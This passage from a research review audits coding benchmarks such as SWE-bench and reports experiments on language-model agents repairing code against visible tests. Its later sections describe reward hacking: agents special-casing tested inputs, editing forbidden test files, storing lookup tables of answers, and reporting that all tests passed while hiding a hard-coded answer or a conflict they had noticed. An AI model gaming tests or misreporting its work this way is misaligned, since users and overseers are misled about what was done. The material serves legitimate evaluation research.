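Some changes also get little review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for performance problems, such as slow code. In a set of 358 closed pull requests for such fixes, third parties reviewed or commented on only 52% of those by agents and 59% of those by humans. In most of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they gave no evidence that the problem was gone. A slow function usually returns the right answer, so a test that checks only the answer will pass both before and after the fix. A maintainer needs to measure the speed of both versions to see whether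 the fix worked, but only one fix in nine included a performance test.

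## Audits of benchmarks for language-model repair

METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Other researchers have audited the tests, mostly by running new tests on patches that agents had submitted. They found tests that accept wrong patches and tests that reject correct ones, often in the same benchmark.

### How SWE-bench decides that an issue is resolved

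SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that resolved an issue. An agent receives the issue text and the code from before the change, and has to write a patch without seeing the developers' patch or tests.

SWE-bench then runs two kinds of test on the patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fixed version. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions, so they can catch regressions. SWE-bench counts the issue as resolved if the patch passes all of them. In the `larger` example, (2, 7) would be the fail-to-pass test and (4, 4) the pass-to-pass test.

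GenProg and Nopol searched for patches that passed the tests they were given. An agent on SWE-bench can't do that because the tests are hidden, so findings about older tools may not apply to it, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out. A wrong patch can still pass if the tests don't cover the inputs on which it fails. The IntroClass experiment used held-out tests to check patches that had already passed one suite. SWE-bench has no second check after its hidden tests, so its score can't show which errors they miss.

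In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people judging each one, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the aim was to remove tasks that a model could fail unfairly, such as those with vague descriptions or overly specific tests. Tests that are too weak are harder for reviewers to identify. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that even experienced engineers struggle to tell whether a test suite is comprehensive. Another subset, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes.

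Much of the interest in SWE-bench Verified scores is commercial. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries on the leaderboard by September 2025, 74 of them from companies. The best entry had resolved 76.8% of the issues.

### A wrong patch that passed

One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy should raise an error if someone tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, but it also raised the error for the point (1, 2) when users switched off automatic evaluation of expressions.

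The check computed the imaginary part of each coordinate, `im(a)`, and raised the error if the result was nonzero. With evaluation off, `im(a)` remained an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true whatever its value. The developers changed the check to determine whether the imaginary part is zero. An agent called CodeStory instead put the whole check under the condition `if evaluate:`, so SymPy skips it when evaluation is off.

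| Version | Real coordinates, evaluation off | Imaginary coordinate, evaluation off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Error, wrong | Error |
| Developers' fix | Creates the point | Error |
| CodeStory's patch | Creates the point | Creates the point, wrong |

SWE-bench's tests included no case with an imaginary coordinate and evaluation turned off, so CodeStory's patch passed. The original program handled that case correctly, though only because it rejected every point, so the patch is a regression. GenProg's libtiff patches, which removed an overflow check, had a similar flaw.

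### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu found the SymPy patch while examining all 877 plausible patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran every test file in each project, because SWE-bench runs only those that the developers changed in their pull request. They ignored failures over coding conventions, such as trailing spaces, and reran the relevant tests 20 times on the developers' version to exclude unstable ones.

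This exposed 68 wrong patches. One of them changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, apparently into a format that Django's existing decoding function could not read. Django's developers already had a test for that function, but it was in a file that SWE-bench never ran.

Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference patch. It traces which functions the developers' tests call on the way to the changed code. It then gives both patches to GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, and prompts it to write a test that calls one of those functions and passes with one patch but fails with the other.

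| Agent | Plausible patches | Failed the full developer suite | Behaved differently from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |
| Total | 877 | 68 | 260 |

Showing the model both patches seems to have been important. On the 133 patches that ran on a recent enough version of Python, two ordinary test generators found no differences, while PatchDiff found a difference for 56 of them. But the ordinary generators often failed to produce any tests, so the gap reflects their reliability as much as what they were designed to look for.

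PatchDiff ran each distinguishing test 20 times on each version and kept it if one version passed every time and the other failed at least once. This filter is lenient. A test that fails at random 5% of the time on both versions would get through about 46% of the time, although it would first have to show a difference by chance in an earlier run.

A patch can also behave differently from the developers' fix without being wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. In one of the uncertain cases, the drawing library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file. The agent's patch discards a figure's link to its window when saving and leaves the link empty when the figure is loaded, whereas with the developers' fix the link is still available after loading. It is unclear from the issue which behaviour the users wanted.

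An estimated 11% of the 877 patches were wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points on average. This estimate applies the sample's proportions to all 260 patches and adds the 23 that only the full developer suite caught. If every uncertain patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. The 11% figure could also be too low because neither check flagged the other 594 patches and nobody inspected them.

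The wrong patches in the 2015 audit mostly removed something from the program, whereas the agents were more inclined to add something. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the developers' because the agent changed behaviour that the developers left alone, and only four because it left out something the developers changed. Unneeded additions caused eight of the 22 definite errors. For example, one patch fixed a Django bug but repeated a nearby line, which put the same item in a list twice.

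### Misread test logs and missing tests

Yu, Zhu and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a wrong patch might pass. The first was a fault in the harness, which uses a short parser for each project to extract test results from the printed log. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line, then a description and the result on the next. In those cases the parser incorrectly read the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name.

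Fixing the parser meant correcting the lists of required tests for 164 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks and 271 of the 500 Verified ones. Relatively few verdicts changed, but some patches the harness had marked as passing now failed. GenProg's harness had also misread PHP's test results.

The second reason was that the tests were too weak. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, and ran them on the reference patch and on the agents' passing patches. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches to decide whether the original suite was at fault.

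One task, from the charting library Seaborn, was to handle missing data when fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values. The original test had values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths, so it failed when only an x value was missing.

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Passing patches rejected after the parser was corrected | 64 | 79 |
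| Tasks found to have insufficient tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Passing patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, rejected by the added tests | 170 (28%) | 92 (16%) |
| Passing patches rejected for either reason | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The 28% and 16% apply only to tasks already known to have insufficient tests. Judging by the scores on the Lite leaderboard, its 44 agents produced about 3,450 passing patches, so the 176 rejected patches are about 5% of these. The method also needs at least one passing patch to compare with the reference, so it could not examine tasks that no agent had solved.

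Even small corrections changed the ranking, because many agents had almost the same score. Amazon's agent led the Verified leaderboard with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6%.

### Tests designed to defeat wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more aggressive method, developed partly by two of UTBoost's researchers. GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests. Code analysis then finds lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes more tests to run any of those lines that the suite has missed.

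A test can run a faulty line and still pass. GPT-5 therefore also writes faulty variants of the developers' fix that pass the original tests. Astropy, an astronomy library, reads a file format in which "NO", in any capitalisation, marks a missing value. One faulty variant recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed the existing tests.

Three language models vote on whether each variant behaves differently from the developers' fix. GPT-5 writes a test to reject any faulty variant that passes the new suite, and loosens any test that an equivalent variant fails. The models' votes matched human judgement on 98 of 100 sampled variants.

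Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the final tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%). Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and the leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. With the faulty variants, the number of tasks on which the new tests rejected at least one patch rose from 198 to 251.

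The paper describes all the rejected patches as semantically incorrect, which is too strong. Its main example is a Django task about passing a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the developers converted the password to a string, but 25 of the agents' patches did not. The added test uses a whole number as the password. The difference is real, and a careful programmer might well guard against it, but the only change requested in the issue, as the paper summarises it, is to how Django passes the password.

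Yu, Cao and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller categories. No category covered correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected, so the analysis doesn't measure how often that happened.

A rejection rate of 20% lies between the 11% and 31% implied by PatchDiff's results. The agents were different, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But it is roughly what one would expect if some of the uncertain patches failed the added tests because they differed from the developers' version.

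### Tests that reject valid fixes

Some of SWE-ABS's own tests were instead too strict. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that those for 53 tasks required details of the developers' patch that a correct fix didn't need. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest when it tried to display certain binary data. The developers' patch converted the data to text safely and cut it off at 42 characters. A generated test then rejected any longer text, although the issue set no limit and pytest's usual one is 240 characters.

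They revised or removed the offending tests before calculating the figure of 2,184. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches is 1,683, so 501 of the rejections, almost a quarter, come from tasks whose tests had already needed correcting. The 53 tasks make up 10.6% of the benchmark, and the paper calls this percentage a false-negative rate. But it is a share of tasks, and the share of valid patches that the tests rejected could be higher or lower.

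Wu and colleagues' SWEPatchTest benchmark measures how well generated test suites separate correct from incorrect patches, using large pools of agents' patches for 619 tasks. In the best configuration, the generated tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the fixed one for 59% of the tasks. They also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled incorrect for only 9% of the tasks. A suite fails this stricter standard if it disagrees with a single label, and the labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, which may themselves be wrong.

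Developers' tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One pylint task asks for type hints to appear in diagrams, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that does the job without a function of that name fails at once.
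- In 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The developers of SymPy had fixed three issues in one pull request. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose the 138 audited tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% flaw rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may include more. An earlier check of SWE-bench Lite covered every task. Wu and colleagues report that the developers of Agentless, a repair system, found that 10% of the task descriptions lacked information a solution needed, including names or exact strings.

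A weak test raises the score of an agent that writes careless patches, while an overly strict one lowers the score of an agent that solves the problem in its own way, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out. Even if an agent's total is about right, many of the individual verdicts could be wrong.

### Memorised fixes and unfair tests

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, close to that limit, when OpenAI published its audit. But some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

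OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, adapting its questions over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the developers' patch or specific details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much.

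Strict tests favour models that have memorised the developers' fix. In the pylint task, for example, even a good patch fails unless it uses the name `get_annotation`, which a model can reproduce if it has memorised the fix. A rising score may therefore partly reflect exposure to the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

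### SWE-bench Pro and its successors

The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. They require larger changes than the older tasks, averaging 107 lines across four files. The benchmark uses code from projects with strong copyleft licences, to reduce the chance that companies had trained on it, and adds requirements and interface details to the task descriptions. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found some memorised material, but much less than for the older tasks, and no model produced a complete patch word for word.

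The harder tasks in SWE-bench Pro did not have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved, and on 97 of them (65%) the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. The figure for Verified was 50%, but that included tasks no agent had solved, which had no passing patch to reject. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on the Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

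The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts at them. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, identified 249 (34%).

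The faults included overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted or contradicted what the tests required, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers gave weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%. SWE-ABS found weak tests far more often, but it counted a task as weakly tested if the new tests it added rejected even one patch. OpenAI's filter may also have been better at spotting unfair failures than undeserved passes, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts.

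About a quarter of the benchmark's tasks had a main fault other than weak tests and should have been very difficult to pass fairly, yet the best model scored 80.3%. It must therefore have passed some of the tasks that reviewers considered broken, perhaps by following the project's conventions, making a lucky guess or recalling the solution from memory. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

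Live benchmarks address only memorisation. SWE-bench Live, for example, keeps collecting recent issues, so evaluators can choose ones newer than a model's training data. Its tests still come from developers' pull requests, so they can be as weak or as strict as those in SWE-bench. Wu and colleagues add that a lower score on newer tasks doesn't prove that a model had memorised the old ones, because the new tasks may be harder.

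Companies have also begun to build benchmarks from scratch or from private code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches against criteria for whether a project could merge them. This method began with the first version, for which open-source maintainers wrote the criteria. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and the others earn partial credit. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The criteria cover design as well as behaviour, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that 54.5% of the patches were wrong. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how the field measures such products.

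Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from private companies, which models are unlikely to have seen. It has only ten tasks, so the top result, 38.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, could change considerably with a different ten. Private tasks are also harder to audit. Researchers could audit SWE-bench because its tasks and tests were public and many agents' developers had published their patches. Outsiders are unlikely to notice if a private benchmark misreads a test log.

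### Proposed rules for reporting results

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would list audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks if one exists. The second score would be especially useful for SWE-bench Verified, where readers could see how much of an agent's lead depends on the disputed tasks.

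Wu and colleagues' audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, published in November 2026, ends with a more detailed set of rules. Evaluators should first state what they are trying to establish, such as that a patch passes certain tests or that it meets the users' requirements. They should then report six kinds of information. The table's right-hand column gives a case where each would have helped.

| What to report | Why it matters |
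|---|---|
| The task as the model received it, the model's version and training cutoff, and any tests or feedback it saw | GPT-5.2 remembered a parameter that the description didn't clearly request |
| How many patches the system produced, how it chose among them, and its budget | Google counted a bug as fixed if any of 20 attempts was valid |
| Which tests judged the patch, and where their expected results came from | SWE-bench left out test files that the developers had not changed |
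| The version of the harness and the result of every test, including skipped tests and timeouts | The parser misread Django's test names |
| The reason for each verdict on correctness, with disagreements and uncertain cases | PatchDiff's inspectors could not decide on 51 of 77 patches |
| The number of cases at each stage, the variation between runs, and the cost of checking | UTBoost's 28% applied to 23 selected tasks, and the share for all of Lite was about 5% |

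Some of the details are stricter than current practice. A test counts as visible to a repair system even if the system receives only a pass/fail result, because repeated results can guide a search even when the test's code is hidden. By that standard, a team that repeatedly adjusts its agent after seeing its benchmark score is also using the hidden tests, although much less directly.

The rules also require anyone evaluating a checking method to report how many valid patches it keeps as well as how many wrong ones it rejects. SWE-ABS reports 2,184 rejections, but nobody knows how many of those patches were valid. Estimating that number would require people to judge a random sample of the rejected patches against the issues they were meant to fix, with "correct" and "uncertain" among the possible answers.

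Wu and colleagues have not tested whether following the rules leads to better decisions, or measured how consistently different people would apply their categories. Most of the information is easy to record, since a harness can save its own logs, but judging correctness takes more effort. PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS all rely on the developers' fix, which an open issue doesn't have. Under the rules, researchers should therefore report such results separately from those of methods that use only what was known when the issue was opened.

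## Experiments on language models that repair code against visible tests

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agents it grades, but agents usually write and run their own tests, and in ordinary work they can often read the project's tests too. They use the results to revise their code, much as GenProg used test results to guide its search. GenProg's only information about the program's purpose was a weighted count of passed tests. A language model also has the issue text and has learned what normal code looks like, which gives it grounds to choose `a > b` over `b != 7` in `larger`, even though both pass.

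A language model can read a test's expected value and write code that returns it, whereas GenProg never read the tests and could pass one improperly only by chance. A model can also write tests, but Wu and colleagues warn that when it writes a broken patch, its test may rest on the same interpretation of the issue.

### Patches refined against generated tests

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how often patches pass a model's own tests but fail the developers' tests. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Using the same model for each task, the repair system Agentless wrote a patch and a separate tool, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue and the original code.

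If the patch failed the generated test, the model looked at the test logs and the relevant code, decided whether the patch or the test was at fault, and rewrote the one at fault. This could repeat up to 15 times. Ahmed and colleagues then ran SWE-bench's hidden tests.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (22%) | 58 (33%) |
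| Further patches that passed after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (64%) | 13 (59%) |
| All patches that passed the generated test | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25%) | 71 (36%) |

Refinement raised the failure rate, which is the share of patches passing the generated test that fail the hidden tests. With Claude, the loop left alone the 229 patches that already passed the generated test, 50 of which failed the hidden tests, and worked on the other 220. It got 22 of those past the generated test, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests, so the failure rate rose from 50 of 229 to 64 of 251.

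Across all the tasks, refinement turned only two patches that had passed the hidden tests into ones that failed, so at least 12 of the 14 had already been failing. Refinement made them pass the generated test, so a developer who trusted that test would have accepted them. But it also resolved a net five more issues.

One issue concerned Django's admin pages, which displayed JSON data in Python's format, with single quotes instead of double. The generated test checked the issue's one example. The refined patch converted values to JSON and showed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. The patch passed the generated test, but the hidden tests also included a value that isn't valid JSON, which Django should display in its Python form.

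Hiding the generated test from the model didn't prevent overfitting. When Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, 14 patches passed instead of 22, and eight of the 14 failed the hidden tests. Of the 16 GPT-4o patches that passed, 11 failed the hidden tests. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can overfit a test without reading it, as GenProg did.

Ahmed and colleagues also gave the loop the developers' own tests for the issue, which a real repair system rarely has. Of the patches that then passed those tests, 13 of 223 from Claude (6%) and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o (11%) still broke regression tests. They also report that using the developers' tests raised the number of issues Claude resolved from 229 to 243. That is more than the 223 Claude patches that passed those tests, so the figures probably cover different sets of patches.

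The 22% and 33% are not exact rates of wrong patches. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate bad patches from bad generated tests, and SWE-bench's hidden tests sometimes reject valid fixes.

### What an agent's own tests check

A generated test can also pass even if it is unrelated to the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of a date-formatting function that mishandles local conventions. An agent edits the function and then checks that it returns a string, which passes but would have passed before the edit too.

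To find out how common this is, Xu and Wu recorded every check that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit, in 643 attempts at 110 tasks. They replayed each check on the original faulty code and on the developers' fix. The table covers the 2,548 checks that passed when the agent ran them and gave a usable result on both versions.

| On the faulty code | On the developers' fix | Checks |
|---|---|---|
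| Fails | Passes | 1,007 (40%) |
| Fails | Fails | 370 (15%) |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 (45%) |
| Passes | Fails | 30 (1%) |

Of the checks, 46% pass on the faulty code, so passing them is no evidence that the agent fixed the bug. They can still catch bad patches. In `larger`, a test on (9, 7) passes on the faulty version but is the test that exposes the patch that deletes a line. These checks are not enough on their own, yet in 23.8% of the attempts without added feedback, the agent submitted a patch after passing only checks of this kind.

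The 370 checks that fail on both versions are a different problem, because reusing them to judge other patches could rule out correct ones. The agent's patch passes these checks but the developers' fix fails them, perhaps because they test details of how the agent wrote its patch.

Xu and Wu then tested whether agents would do better if they knew this. In one group of attempts, they followed each passing check with a reminder that it might not cover the reported problem. In another, they also told the agent whether the check passed on the original code. The share of attempts that ended with no evidence about the bug fell from 24% to 21% with the reminder alone, and to 14% when the result on the original code was added. But the share of issues resolved hardly changed, at 66%, 66% and 67%.

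The replay result may not help other models. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder alone seemed to help, and adding the replay result made no detectable difference.

### Tests that contradict the specification

It is often hard to tell from a passing patch whether the model solved the problem or worked around the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that no correct program can pass. A language model altered the tests of existing benchmarks in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces an expected value with a wrong one, so a test for `larger(9, 7)` might require 7. A "conflicting" change keeps the right assertion and adds a wrong one, so the function would have to return both 9 and 7.

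They made both versions of 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 short programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit repeatedly, but they were told to leave the tests alone and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. A model's "cheating rate" is the share of impossible tasks it passes.

GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

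The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, and on the one-off tasks they mostly special-cased the tested input. For a Django task that required one error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed another test by counting calls to a function and returning a different answer on the second call.

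Some of the SWE-bench tasks had faults that Zhong and colleagues hadn't intended. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken. Some files didn't compile, for example. An agent can hardly pass such a file without repairing it, and the benchmark isn't meant to measure that behaviour.

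The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5's rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strict ones, while o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate was 66% under looser wording and 54% under strict. Letting the model hand a flawed task back to a person, which ended the attempt at once, worked better there. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

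Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, as one would expect, since a model can't easily match a wrong value it hasn't seen. It also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but a model could still write code that special-cased them.

### Results for newer models

Those models are all more than a year old. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer ones in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. One task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but the incorrect test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts. The middle column counts attempts in which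 the model changed its program to pass the incorrect test or edited the test file.

| Model | Fitted the bad test or edited it | Of these, clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The instructions partly explain the high numbers. The agent was told to follow the description and not to modify the test file, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Either could reasonably be read as the priority. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the description priority and allowing the agent to leave the test failing, none of the seven models fitted the bad test in 280 attempts.

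However, ambiguous instructions don't excuse failing to report the conflict. The models noted the conflict in their reasoning in 454 of the 467 attempts counted in the table, but only 142 of the final reports explained it clearly. In a binary search task, Gemini added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact list in the test, then reported that all the tests had passed. Kimi usually broke the specification too, but it told the user and asked for the test to be corrected.

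Adding a single sentence to the instructions can also raise the rate of special-casing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave ImpossibleBench problems to GPT-5.6 Luna with a rule against special-casing, and agents working alone broke the rule in 7% of cases. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, 30 of 68 broke it. Among agents who saw a teammate's special-cased solution marked as accepted, 94% broke the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its attempts, even when it could see such a solution.

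*CheatBench* (September 2026) tested some still newer models and found no cheating on software-engineering tasks by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The cheating rate on these tasks was 10% for Claude Fable 5.1, 15% for Grok 4.7, 53% for Kimi K3 and 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-6 Astra cheated on 90% of the mathematics tasks and all of the routine computation tasks, so a model that doesn't cheat on software engineering can still take shortcuts elsewhere.

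### When a correct program can pass

Contradictory tests show what a model does when it can't pass honestly, so they probably overstate how often it special-cases in ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems with their original tests, most of which the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems with fair tests, GPT-5 hard-coded answers once, Claude Sonnet 4 three times and Gemini 2.5 Pro never. On the other nine, whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, the models hard-coded answers four, three and two times, respectively.

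Claude Sonnet 4 more often wrote a partial solution, such as one that computed correct answers for small inputs and returned a fixed answer for large ones. It did this on about 30 of the 145 problems. Three of these solutions passed every test, including those Gabor and colleagues had held out. Held-out tests drawn from the same suite can have the same gaps as the visible ones.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Each visible test checked one feature, while the held-out tests combined features that the specification already required to work together. An outer search ran the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the program to develop further.

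One search used GPT-5.2-Codex to write a C compiler. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answer for each input. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The outer search selected the table because it compared programs only by their visible scores, so the model's knowledge of what a compiler is did not affect the choice. Hill climbing had similarly collected stored answers on the Collatz problem.

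Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, but some of it comes from unfinished work on a hard problem. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap for the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either.

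An agent can get the tested behaviour right without delivering what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour on a demonstration page. In six runs without access to the suite, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the 11 runs where an agent ran the suite as it worked, its final version always passed 221 or 222 tests, although the agent saw only the tests' names and results.

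In seven of those 11 runs, however, the agent had put some of the behaviour, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding library code was missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the unused library code, which did not change the test results. The suite did not check that the page used the library. A test that built its own page from the library would have caught the problem.
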